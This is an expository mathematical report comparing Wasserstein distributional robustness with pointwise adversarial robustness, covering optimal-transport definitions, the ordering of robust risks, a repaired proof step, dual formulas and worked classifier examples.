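# Wasserstein robustness of finite order and adversarial robustness: why the first is stronger, and how their regularisers differ

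## Two definitions of robustness to changed inputs

A machine-learning model is robust if it keeps predicting well when its inputs change. Theorists mostly use two definitions. *Adversarial robustness* limits how far each input may move, while *Wasserstein robustness* limits how far the whole data distribution may move, as measured by a distance from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another as efficiently as possible. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, describe these as two adversaries, one who perturbs data points and one who perturbs the distribution that generates them.

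The two definitions arose from different concerns. Work on adversarial robustness grew rapidly after Szegedy and colleagues noticed in 2013 that changes to an image too small for a person to see could make a neural network misclassify it. Wasserstein robustness belongs to distributionally robust optimisation, which addresses the concern that a decision tuned to a sample may do badly on future data, because nobody knows the distribution those data will follow. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces that field to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a seller who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

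### Loss and risk

A data point $z=(x,y)$ consists of an input $x$, such as the pixel values of an image, and a label $y$. A model $f$ turns the input into a score $f(x)$, and a *loss* $\ell(f,z)$ measures how badly the score fits the label. For labels $+1$ and $-1$, a common choice is the hinge loss, $\max\{0,\,1-yf(x)\}$. It is zero when the score has the same sign as the label and an absolute value of at least 1, and it increases linearly as $yf(x)$ falls below 1. If the label is $+1$, a score of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.6 and a score of $-2$ gives a loss of 3.

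The *risk* of a model $f$ is its expected loss $\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\,\ell(f,z)$ under the data distribution $P$. Since $P$ is usually unknown, a learner instead computes the *empirical risk*, the average loss on a sample of $n$ points. This is the expected loss under the distribution that puts weight $1/n$ on each sample point. Both robust risks below can therefore be defined around either distribution, and from here on $P$ denotes whichever one is the reference.

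### One budget per input

*Adversarial risk* is the expected loss after an attacker has replaced each input by the worst one within distance $\varepsilon$:

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{\|w\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f,(x+w,\,y)\big)\Big].$$

The supremum, "sup", is the largest value, or the smallest upper bound if no movement $w$ reaches it. The norm $\|w\|$ measures the size of the movement, for example by its Euclidean length or by the largest change in any one pixel. At $\varepsilon=0$ the formula gives the ordinary risk.

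The attacker chooses the worst movement for each input separately, and the losses are averaged afterwards. Each input has its own limit of $\varepsilon$, so moving one input by less than $\varepsilon$ does not allow the attacker to move another by more.

### Moving a whole distribution

The Wasserstein definition relies on a distance between distributions. Kuhn and colleagues picture two distributions as two piles of sand. A *coupling* is a plan for turning one pile into the other, and it specifies what share of the sand at each starting place goes to each destination. Formally, it is a joint distribution $\pi$ of original and moved points $(z,z')$ whose marginals are the two given distributions.

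Many couplings usually exist. Let $P$ put half its weight at 0 and half at 10 on a line, and let $Q$ put half at 1 and half at 11. One plan shifts everything right by 1. Another sends the sand at 0 to 11 and the sand at 10 to 1, over distances of 11 and 9. Both produce $Q$, but the second is wasteful, and the Wasserstein distance counts only the cheapest plan. For an order $p$ from 1 up to but not including infinity, it is

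$$W_p(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[d(z,z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $d$ is the distance between two points and "inf" is the smallest value over all couplings, or the floor beneath them. The expression in the large brackets is a power mean of the distances moved. At $p=1$ it is the plain average, at $p=2$ the root mean square. Raising $p$ gives more weight to the long journeys.

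At $p=\infty$ only the longest journey counts:

$$W_\infty(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\ \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\, d(z,z').$$

The essential supremum, "ess sup", is the largest distance moved, ignoring movements of probability zero. As Kuhn and colleagues point out, the amount of sand that travels the longest distance is then irrelevant. If one grain must travel a mile and no other grain travels farther, the two piles are a mile apart. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, contrasts a limit on the average displacement at finite orders with a limit on the worst displacement at infinite order.

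*Wasserstein robust risk* of order $p$ is the largest expected loss over all distributions within distance $\varepsilon$ of the reference:

$$R_p(\varepsilon)=\sup_{Q:\;W_p(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\,\ell(f,z).$$

### One budget for all inputs

Take a sample of $n$ inputs and let $t_i$ be the distance that input $i$ moves. Adversarial risk requires $t_i\le\varepsilon$ for every $i$. Wasserstein robust risk of finite order requires only

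$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon .$$

The attacker now has one purse for the whole sample and may empty it on a few inputs if the rest stay put. Moving a share $m$ of the data by a distance $D$ uses up $m^{1/p}D$ of the radius. For 100 inputs that lie far apart from one another, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Order $p$ | Wasserstein distance after one input moves by 1 | Farthest that one input can move alone at radius 0.1 |
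|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0.1 |

If only one of 100 equally weighted inputs moves, Wasserstein robustness of order 1 lets it move 100 times as far as adversarial risk does. At order 10, it can move about 1.6 times as far. At order infinity, an input can no longer move farther because others stay still, and the two risks coincide under mild conditions.

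*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) draws the same contrast between pointwise attacks, which have a uniform bound on every input, and distributional attacks, which perturb inputs unevenly. Uneven perturbation is useful because an attacker gains more from moving some inputs than others. Suppose that five out of 100 images lie 0.3 away from the point where a classifier changes its answer, and the rest are either already misclassified or far from any change. With a radius of 0.1 per image, an attacker causes no new errors. With a shared radius of 0.1 and $p=2$, the squared movements may add up to $100\times0.1^2=1$. Moving the five near images takes only $5\times0.09=0.45$, so the attacker can make the classifier misclassify all five. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) describes an attack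 based on this principle, which can "save" budget for the images that need it.

A coupling may split a data point, sending half its weight to one place and half to another, so the Wasserstein ball contains more than lists of moved points. The highest risk over lists $t_1,\dots,t_n$ can therefore be lower than $R_p(\varepsilon)$. However, Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026) proved in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* that for linear regression with squared error, and for every order $p$ from 2 to infinity, some list attains $R_p(\varepsilon)$.

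The other refinement is to impose the radius on each class separately, as Pydi and Jog do. Their attacker cannot move pictures of cats less in order to move pictures of dogs further. Their finite-order risk is therefore at most as large as $R_p(\varepsilon)$ as defined above, where the radius applies to all inputs together. At $p=\infty$ the two risks are equal, because a cap on the longest movement holds overall exactly when it holds in every class.

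### Labels stay where they are

In both definitions only the input moves. Adversarial risk has this built in, because the attacker turns $(x,y)$ into $(x+w,y)$. The Wasserstein distance needs an explicit rule, and Stefansson and colleagues supply one by making any change of label infinitely expensive:

$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\|x-x'\|+\infty\cdot|y-y'|,$$

where the last term is zero if the labels agree. No plan of finite cost then touches a label. Without such a rule an attacker in the Wasserstein setting could also relabel data, and the comparison would mix two differences: how the attacker shares the budget, and what the attacker may change.

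### Slopes and penalties

How much moving an input can increase the loss depends on how steep the loss is. For a linear score $\theta^\top x$, the largest change in the score per unit of input movement is the *dual norm* of the weights, $\|\theta\|_*=\sup_{\|w\|\le1}\theta^\top w$. With $\theta=(3,-4)$, the dual norm is 5 if movement is measured by Euclidean length and 7 if each coordinate may change by up to 1.

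A *Lipschitz constant* serves the same purpose for nonlinear functions. It is a number $L$ such that the function never changes by more than $L$ times the distance its input moves. The hinge loss of a linear classifier has the Lipschitz constant $\|\theta\|_*$. The function $x^2$ has no Lipschitz constant on the whole line, because it keeps getting steeper, but it has a *slope* at each point. The slope is the fastest local rate of increase, which for $x^2$ is $2|x|$. For a differentiable loss, the slope is the dual norm of the gradient with respect to the input.

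A *regulariser* is the amount by which a robust risk exceeds the ordinary risk, or a formula that bounds or approximates it. The simplest example is at order 1. If the loss has Lipschitz constant $L$, moving an input a distance $t$ raises the loss by at most $Lt$. The average distance is at most $\varepsilon$, so $R_1(\varepsilon)$ exceeds the ordinary risk by at most $\varepsilon L$. Kuhn and colleagues report that this bound is exact for logistic regression and many other linear prediction models. Peyré cautions that for a given loss the excess may be smaller than the bound.

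Other orders involve the *conjugate order* $p^*$, defined by $1/p+1/p^*=1$. Order 2 is its own conjugate, order 4 has conjugate $4/3$, and orders 1 and infinity are conjugate to each other. If the $p$-th power mean of the movements is capped at $\varepsilon$, an attacker can raise the average of a roughly linear loss by $\varepsilon$ times the $p^*$-th power mean of the slopes. For two inputs with slopes 3 and 4, the average loss rises by $3.5\varepsilon$ with separate budgets (order infinity) and by about $3.54\varepsilon$ at order 2. At order 1 the attacker moves only the steeper input, by $2\varepsilon$, and the average loss rises by $4\varepsilon$.

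### From the sample to new data

A learner wants low risk on data not yet seen. A *generalisation bound* is a guarantee, with a stated probability, that the risk on new data is at most some quantity computed on the sample plus an error term. The error term depends on how flexible the models are, and *Rademacher complexity* measures that flexibility by asking how well a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions can fit pure noise:

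$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n(\mathcal{F})=\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\Big],$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ by the toss of a fair coin. A class with a single function scores 0, since it cannot adapt to the coins. A class that can produce every pattern of $+1$ and $-1$ on the sample, and no other values, scores 1. Linear functions $\theta^\top x$ with weights of Euclidean length at most $M$, on inputs of length at most $R$, score at most $MR/\sqrt n$.

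Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, use a standard bound of this kind. For a loss between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the score, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{risk}\;\le\;\text{empirical risk}\;+\;2\,\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n(\mathcal{F})\;+\;3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)\,/\,(2n)}\,.$$

With 10,000 data points, $M=R=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the complexity term is 0.02 and the last term is about 0.04. If the average loss on the sample is 0.10, the risk on new data is therefore at most about 0.16, with 95% confidence.

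### Symbols that clash

Here $p$ is the Wasserstein order, $\varepsilon$ the radius and $\delta$ the probability that a guarantee fails. Notation varies between papers. Khim and Loh write $p$ for the norm on inputs, $q$ for the exponent of its dual norm and $s$ for the Wasserstein order. Stefansson and colleagues use $p$ for the order, but $\delta$ for the radius and $\varepsilon$ for noise in the labels. Kuhn and colleagues write $r$ for the radius, and Peyré writes $\rho$.

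The terminology also varies between papers. Pydi and Jog use "adversarial risk" for both quantities, and *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) uses "Wasserstein adversarial risk" for what this report calls the Wasserstein robust risk. Readers therefore can't tell from the term "adversarial risk" alone whether the cap applies to each input or to a mean.

### Where the comparison comes from

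Staib and Jegelka linked the two notions in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* before Khim and Loh compared them. Khim and Loh aimed to bound the adversarial risk of linear classifiers and neural networks on new data. They replace each model with a transformed one whose ordinary loss is at least the worst loss of the original, then apply the standard theory to the transformed models.

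In an appendix, they relate their results to the Wasserstein literature and call Wasserstein robustness "a stronger notion than adversarial robustness". They add that the regularisation terms in their bounds reflect this difference. For linear classifiers, their penalty shrinks when few data points are close enough to the decision boundary for a perturbation to misclassify them, whereas the usual Wasserstein penalty does not shrink.

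That remark leaves open whether Wasserstein robustness is stricter for every model and every loss, or only when both definitions use the same radius. It also leaves open how much the extra strictness increases the penalties, and what guarantees about new data it adds.

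## Why the finite-order risk is never smaller at the same radius

For a fixed model, the robust risks at a common radius $\varepsilon$ form a chain:

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon)=R_\infty(\varepsilon)\le R_q(\varepsilon)\le R_p(\varepsilon)\le R_1(\varepsilon)\qquad\text{for }1\le p\le q<\infty.$$

Khim and Loh's Lemma 22 is the equality on the left, and their Lemma 23 is the inequality $R_\infty\le R_p$ for every order $p$. The remaining inequalities, between finite orders, follow by nearly the same argument as Lemma 23. One step in the proof of Lemma 22 is wrong, but a compactness argument repairs it.

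### Adversarial risk as a Wasserstein risk

We can show that $R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon)\le R_\infty(\varepsilon)$ by turning the pointwise attack into a distribution. For each data point $z=(x,y)$, let $w^*(z)$ be a movement of size at most $\varepsilon$ that maximises the loss. Let $Q$ be the distribution of $(x+w^*(z),\,y)$ when $z$ is drawn from $P$. No point moves farther than $\varepsilon$, so $W_\infty(Q,P)\le\varepsilon$, and the expected loss under $Q$ is $R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon)$. Khim and Loh assume that the loss is continuous or takes only finitely many values, which ensures that $w^*(z)$ exists.

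For the opposite inequality, take any $Q$ with $W_\infty(Q,P)\le\varepsilon$, and suppose that some coupling $\pi$ turns $P$ into $Q$ without moving any point farther than $\varepsilon$. Each moved point $z'$ then lies in the ball over which adversarial risk takes its supremum, so its loss is at most the worst loss in that ball. Averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{z'\sim Q}\,\ell(f,z')=\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\,\ell(f,z')\le\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{\|w\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f,(x+w,y)\big)\Big]=R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon).$$

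This holds for every $Q$ in the ball, so $R_\infty(\varepsilon)\le R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon)$.

### The faulty step and its repair

The argument assumed that a suitable coupling exists. But $W_\infty$ is defined as an infimum, so the definition directly gives only a sequence of couplings, the $k$-th of which moves no point farther than $\varepsilon+1/k$. Khim and Loh write $w_k$ for the movement under the $k$-th coupling. All the $w_k$ lie in one bounded set, and from this Khim and Loh conclude that a subsequence converges almost surely (everywhere except on a set of probability zero).

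Unlike a bounded sequence of numbers, a bounded sequence of random variables may have no convergent subsequence. For example, let $P$ be uniform on the vertical segment from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$, and let $Q$ put half its weight on a parallel segment at distance $\varepsilon$ to the left and half on one at distance $\varepsilon$ to the right. For each $k$, we can move $P$ to $Q$ by cutting the original segment into $2^k$ equal pieces, then sending the lower half of each piece to the left and the upper half to the right, with each half stretched to the full length of the piece. No point moves farther than $\varepsilon+2^{-k}$. But for any two different values of $k$, half of all points go to opposite sides under the two plans, so no subsequence of the movements converges.

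We can avoid this problem by taking the limit of the couplings instead of the movements. The couplings of two fixed distributions form a compact set under weak convergence, the kind of convergence in which the average of every bounded continuous function converges. Some subsequence of the couplings therefore converges to a coupling $\pi$ of $P$ and $Q$. For every $j$, all the couplings from the $j$-th on have all their weight on pairs of points at most $\varepsilon+1/j$ apart. These pairs form a closed set, so the weak limit $\pi$ also has all its weight on them. This holds for every $j$, so $\pi$ moves no point farther than $\varepsilon$, except with probability zero. In the example with the segments, $\pi$ splits the weight at every point, sending half straight left and half straight right.

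Pydi and Jog (2022) state in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that $W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon$ exactly when some coupling of $P$ and $Q$ moves points by at most $\varepsilon$ with probability 1, which completes the proof.

The claim that Wasserstein robustness is the stronger notion needs only $R_{\mathrm{adv}}\le R_\infty$, the half of Lemma 22 that constructs a distribution from an attack. The faulty step is in the other half, which shows that the infinite-order risk is no larger than the adversarial risk, so the flaw does not affect this claim.

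### Conditions on the loss and the distance

Later authors proved the equality under different conditions. Kuhn and colleagues assume that the data lie in a closed and bounded set and that the loss is upper semicontinuous, meaning that the loss at a point is never below the limit of the losses at points approaching it. The 0–1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, is upper semicontinuous if points on the decision boundary count as errors. Under these conditions a worst distribution exists, and shifting each data point to its worst position within the radius produces it. They credit the result to Gao and coauthors, who found it in 2017 for discrete reference distributions and later extended it to general ones.

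Pydi and Jog address the more basic problem that adversarial risk may not be well defined. The worst loss within $\varepsilon$ is a supremum over uncountably many movements. Such a supremum may not be measurable, and then it has no expected value. They show that for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a Borel set (a set built from open sets by countably many operations) that stops being Borel when enlarged by $\varepsilon$ in all directions. If a classifier errs exactly on such a set, its adversarial error rate is the probability of the enlarged set, which is undefined if the probability is defined only on Borel sets. They solve this by extending the probability to a larger family of sets that contains all these enlargements. Adversarial risk then exists and equals $R_\infty$ for every non-negative Borel measurable loss. The problem doesn't arise for a finite sample, because the risk is then an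 average of $n$ suprema.

The equality also depends on the distance. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove it for any measurable loss whose expected value is above minus infinity, provided that the distance is continuous and the space is Polish, a broad class that includes $\mathbb{R}^d$. They also show that it can fail when the distance is not continuous. On the unit square, let the distance between two distinct points be 101 plus their horizontal separation if they are at the same height, and 100 plus their horizontal and vertical separations otherwise. The data lie uniformly on the left edge, and the loss is 1 on the right edge and 0 elsewhere. The distance from the left edge to the right is 102 straight across, or 101 plus the change in height. It is always more than 101, so the adversarial risk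 at radius 101 is 0. But a plan that changes every height by a tiny amount moves points barely more than 101, so the infimum over plans is exactly 101, and $R_\infty(101)=1$. No plan attains this infimum, so the repair above would fail here. Distances that come from a norm on the inputs do not have this problem.

The infinite cost of changing a label is not continuous either, but this causes no problem with finitely many labels. At infinite order, any label cost above $\varepsilon$ rules out relabelling, just as an infinite cost does.

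### Nested balls

Lemma 23 uses the fact that a power mean never exceeds the largest value. If a coupling moves no point farther than $\varepsilon$, the $p$-th power mean of its movements is at most $\varepsilon$, so $W_p(P,Q)\le\varepsilon$. Every distribution in the infinite-order ball therefore lies in the order-$p$ ball. A supremum over a larger set can't be smaller, so $R_\infty(\varepsilon)\le R_p(\varepsilon)$. Khim and Loh again work with couplings whose longest movement is at most $\varepsilon+1/k$, but here they take a limit of numbers, which is sound.

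The same reasoning puts the finite orders in sequence, because power means rise with the exponent. For $p\le q$ the function $t^{q/p}$ is convex, and Jensen's inequality gives

$$\big(\mathbb{E}\,d(z,z')^p\big)^{q/p}\le\mathbb{E}\,d(z,z')^q .$$

Taking $q$-th roots and then the infimum over couplings yields $W_p(P,Q)\le W_q(P,Q)$. The order-$q$ ball lies inside the order-$p$ ball, and $R_q(\varepsilon)\le R_p(\varepsilon)$.

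Suppose a sample consists of two inputs far apart, and an attacker moves one by 0.1 and the other by 0.3. The Wasserstein distance between the original and the moved sample is 0.2 at order 1, about 0.224 at order 2, about 0.253 at order 4 and 0.3 at infinite order. A radius of 0.25 therefore allows the attack at orders 1 and 2 but not at order 4 or infinite order.

The risks can also be equal, as they are for the absolute error $|y-\theta^\top x|$ of a linear model. An attacker who can move each data point by up to $\varepsilon$ can raise the error at every point by exactly $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$. The Lipschitz constant of this loss is also $\|\theta\|_*$, so an attacker at order 1 can't raise the average error by more than $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$. The chain then gives the same risk at every order in between. Zhang and colleagues find the same pattern in a financial problem, where the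 worst-case mean absolute deviation of a portfolio's loss exceeds the ordinary one by the radius times the dual norm of the portfolio weights, at every order from 1 to infinity. The risks differ between orders when an attacker can raise the loss more at some inputs than at others, or when long movements raise it more per unit of distance than short ones.

### The price of movement

The definition of $R_p$ asks for a supremum over distributions, which is awkward to compute. For finite $p$ and any positive radius, a dual formula replaces it with a search over one number:

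$$R_p(\varepsilon)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon^p+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Big[\sup_{z'}\big\{\ell(f,z')-\lambda\,d(z,z')^p\big\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the penalty for movement. Moving a point from $z$ to $z'$ incurs a penalty of $\lambda\,d(z,z')^p$, and the attacker chooses the $z'$ that maximises the loss minus this penalty. The term $\lambda\varepsilon^p$ is the penalty for using the whole budget. Once $\lambda$ is fixed, the attacker can choose where to move each data point separately, even though all the points share one budget.

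It is easy to see that every price gives an upper bound. If a coupling spends at most the budget, so that $\mathbb{E}\,d(z,z')^p\le\varepsilon^p$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(f,z')=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f,z')-\lambda d(z,z')^p\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,d(z,z')^p\le\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Big[\sup_{z'}\{\ell(f,z')-\lambda d(z,z')^p\}\Big]+\lambda\varepsilon^p .$$

Zhang and colleagues give a short proof that the best of these bounds is exact. Given two attacks with different budgets, an attacker can apply one to half the weight of every point and the other to the other half. This mixture uses the average of the two budgets and achieves the average of the two expected losses. The worst expected loss is therefore a concave function of the budget $b=\varepsilon^p$. A concave curve is the lower envelope of the lines that touch it from above, and the dual formula recovers the curve from those lines. The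 minimising $\lambda$ is the slope of the line that touches at $b$. Where the curve is smooth, this slope is the extra loss the attacker could gain per unit of extra budget.

One step in this proof is valid only under a condition. The height of each line comes from the best overall plan at the penalty $\lambda$, and the formula replaces that plan with the best destination for each point separately. Zhang and colleagues show that the formula holds at every positive radius exactly when this replacement is valid at every positive penalty. It is always valid for a finite sample, and for any measurable loss on a Polish space. Earlier proofs needed stronger assumptions. Several required a finite sample and a convex space, and another required an upper semicontinuous loss. Gao and Kleywegt (2016) came close to the same generality in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein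 Distance*, with a longer proof that constructs a nearly worst distribution.

A single data point shows the formula at work. Take the 0–1 loss, and suppose that a classifier gets the point right and that the nearest input it gets wrong lies at distance $D$. At price $\lambda$ the attacker either stays put and gains 0, or moves by $D$ and gains $1-\lambda D^p$. The expression to minimise is

$$\lambda\varepsilon^p+\max\{0,\,1-\lambda D^p\}.$$

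If $\varepsilon<D$, the minimum is at $\lambda=D^{-p}$, the smallest $\lambda$ at which moving the data point across the boundary brings no net gain, and the risk is $(\varepsilon/D)^p$. The attack that attains this risk splits the data point and moves a fraction $(\varepsilon/D)^p$ of its weight across the boundary. If $\varepsilon\ge D$, the minimum is at $\lambda=0$ and the risk is 1. Adversarial risk does not allow the point to be split, so it jumps from 0 to 1 when $\varepsilon$ reaches $D$.

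*Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* sets the finite-order and infinite-order formulas side by side, and the infinite-order one has no penalty on movement. It is just the average of the pointwise suprema, because no point can use movement left over from another. Kuhn and colleagues derive this case from a different penalty, which is zero for movements up to $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ for anything longer. If the loss is bounded, a large enough $\lambda$ outweighs any gain from a longer movement, so only the worst loss within $\varepsilon$ remains.

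### When the finite-order risk is infinite

The dual formula also shows when the finite-order risk is useless. Suppose the loss grows faster than distance to the power $p$, so that the ratio of loss to $d(z,z')^p$ is unbounded as $z'$ moves away from $z$. Then, for every $\lambda$, the attacker can make the loss exceed the penalty $\lambda d(z,z')^p$ by any amount by moving $z'$ far enough. The supremum inside the formula is therefore infinite, and $R_p(\varepsilon)=\infty$ for every radius $\varepsilon>0$.

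Suppose the data is a single point at 0 on a line, the loss is $x^2$, and the radius is 0.1. At order 1, the attacker may move a share $0.1/D$ of the weight by a distance $D$, for an expected loss of $(0.1/D)\times D^2=0.1D$. Moving a thousandth of the weight by 100 gives an expected loss of 10, and moving a hundred-thousandth by 10,000 gives 1,000. At order 2, the attacker may move only a share $0.01/D^2$, so the expected loss is 0.01 whatever the distance. The worst-case expected squared error is therefore bounded only if the order is at least 2.

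Zhang and colleagues note that the worst expected loss is either finite at every radius or infinite at every positive radius, because it is concave in the budget. Their examples include the entropic risk measure, the logarithm of an expected exponential. Its worst case is infinite at every finite order, because an exponential outgrows every power of distance, but it rises by only a finite amount at infinite order. An exponential loss is therefore an exception to the rule that $R_p$ falls towards $R_{\mathrm{adv}}$ as $p$ grows.

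If the loss has Lipschitz constant $L$, the worst-case risk at every order, even $R_1$, exceeds the ordinary risk by at most $\varepsilon L$. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that the same bound limits how far the risk can fall. For a convex Lipschitz loss on an unbounded space, the later survey by Kuhn and colleagues constructs order-1 attacks that move a share $q$ of the probability mass by a distance $\varepsilon/q$ in the steepest direction. The expected loss approaches its upper limit as $q$ shrinks towards zero, but usually no distribution attains that limit.

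Bounded inputs also prevent infinite risk. If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, no image can move very far, and a continuous loss has a finite maximum. Some risks are therefore infinite only because the attacker is allowed to use inputs that could never occur.

### What "stronger" means

The ordering requires both risks to use the same model, loss, input norm, reference distribution and radius, with labels fixed in both. The radius is the easiest condition to overlook, because $\varepsilon$ often has different values in the two risks.

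We can use the single data point from above to compare the risks at different radii. Its adversarial risk at radius 0.1 is 1 if $D\le0.1$ and 0 otherwise, and its order-1 risk at radius $\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon/D$, capped at 1.

| Distance $D$ to the nearest error | $R_{\mathrm{adv}}(0.1)$ | $R_1(0.1)$ | $R_1(0.04)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

At equal radii, the order-1 risk is at least as large as the adversarial risk in both rows. With a Wasserstein radius of 0.04, it is smaller than the adversarial risk in the first row and larger in the second. At every finite order, either risk can be larger when the Wasserstein radius is positive but below the adversarial radius. The finite-order risk is smaller for a point whose distance lies between the two radii, and larger for a point whose distance exceeds both. If the Wasserstein radius is larger than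 the adversarial radius, the finite-order risk is still at least as large as the adversarial risk, because $R_p$ never falls as its radius grows.

The inequality can fail if the two risks use different norms, just as it can if they use different radii. In an image of 784 pixels, an attacker who may change each pixel by 0.1 can move the image a Euclidean distance of 2.8, since $0.1\times\sqrt{784}=2.8$. An adversarial risk that caps the change in each pixel at 0.1 may therefore exceed an order-1 risk with a Euclidean radius of 0.1. The inequality can also fail if the reference distributions differ. A small sample may contain no inputs near the decision boundary, so its Wasserstein robust risk can be lower than the adversarial risk under the distribution that generated the sample.

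*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) applies the equality at infinite order to an attacker who shifts each training input by at most $\varepsilon$ before the learner sees the data. The original distribution then lies in the infinite-order ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the corrupted one, so the ordinary risk on the original data is at most the adversarial risk on the corrupted data. Adversarial training on the corrupted data therefore reduces an upper bound on that ordinary risk. Tao and colleagues point out that the guarantee disappears if the defender's radius is smaller than the attacker's, and that the bound may be loose if the defender's radius is larger. Because the balls are nested, $R_p(\varepsilon)$ around the corrupted data is also a valid bound, but never a tighter one.

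A guarantee thus passes in one direction only. If a model's $R_p(\varepsilon)$ is at most 0.1, so is its $R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon)$, but a low adversarial risk promises nothing about the finite orders. Nor does it follow that a learner who wants low adversarial risk should minimise $R_p$. Let $f_{\mathrm{adv}}$ minimise the adversarial risk and $f_p$ minimise the Wasserstein robust risk over the same set of models. Then

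$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f_{\mathrm{adv}})\le R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f_p)\le R_p(f_p),$$

where every risk has radius $\varepsilon$. By the left-hand inequality, training for the stronger notion never gives a lower adversarial risk on the reference distribution, and it may give a higher one. Khim and Loh accordingly call distributional robustness "relatively conservative" for the adversarial problem when good robust classifiers exist.

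Subtracting the ordinary risk from every term of the chain gives the same ordering for the exact regularisers. Bounds on the regularisers may not follow this ordering. For example, a loose upper bound on the adversarial regulariser can exceed the exact regulariser at order 1.

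## A fixed classifier: error rates as the order grows

Beyond ordering the risks, we can calculate the exact gaps between them for the 0–1 loss. An attacker gains the same amount from every correctly classified point that crosses into the *error region*, the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong given the point's label. Robust risk is therefore the largest share of probability that an attacker can push into that region, and it depends only on how far the points are from the region.

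Suppose four equally likely points lie at distances 0.05, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.4 from the error region, and the radius is 0.1. Inputs exactly on the decision boundary count as errors. An attacker who can move each point by up to 0.1 can push only the nearest one into the error region, so the adversarial risk is 0.25.

### Nearest points first

With a shared budget, moving a share $m$ of the probability by a distance $D$ uses up $mD^p$ of a total of $\varepsilon^p$.

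At order 1 the total is 0.1. Moving the three nearest points costs $0.25\times(0.05+0.15+0.2)=0.1$, which is exactly the whole budget, so $R_1=0.75$.

At order 2 the total is 0.01, and moving the two nearest points uses $0.25\times(0.05^2+0.15^2)=0.00625$ of it. Moving all of the third point would take another 0.01, but only 0.00375 remains. That is enough to move $0.00375/0.2^2\approx0.094$ of the probability, a little over a third of the point's weight, so $R_2\approx0.594$.

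At order 10, moving the nearest point uses almost none of the budget. The rest is enough to move a share of only 0.017 over the distance of 0.15, so $R_{10}\approx0.267$.

The best plan moves the nearest points first and splits the last one if the budget runs out partway. This is optimal because every unit of probability adds the same amount of error and the nearest units use the least budget. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, recognise this as a fractional knapsack problem, the problem of packing divisible goods into a bag of limited capacity. They state it for order 1, but they allow a general measure of movement, so replacing each distance by its $p$-th power covers the other finite orders. The dual formula confirms the result at order 2, where the multiplier $\lambda=1/0.2^2=25$ gives an upper bound of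 0.594, which the plan above attains.

The rule splits at most one point. Splitting matters with four points, because an attacker who couldn't split them could reach an error rate of at most 0.5 at order 2. With 10,000 equally weighted points, splitting adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the error rate.

### Convergence to the adversarial risk

For any loss between 0 and 1, and not only the 0–1 loss, two inequalities tie the finite-order risk to adversarial risks at larger radii. For every $t>\varepsilon$,

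$$\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{t}\Big)^p R_{\mathrm{adv}}(t)\;\le\;R_p(\varepsilon)\;\le\;R_{\mathrm{adv}}(t)+\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{t}\Big)^p .$$

The upper bound comes from Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity with mean $M$ is at least $a$ with probability at most $M/a$. If a coupling satisfies $\mathbb{E}\,d(z,z')^p\le\varepsilon^p$, then at most a share $(\varepsilon/t)^p$ of the probability moves farther than $t$. Since no loss exceeds 1, that share adds at most $(\varepsilon/t)^p$ to the expected loss. The rest moves at most $t$, so it contributes at most $R_{\mathrm{adv}}(t)$.

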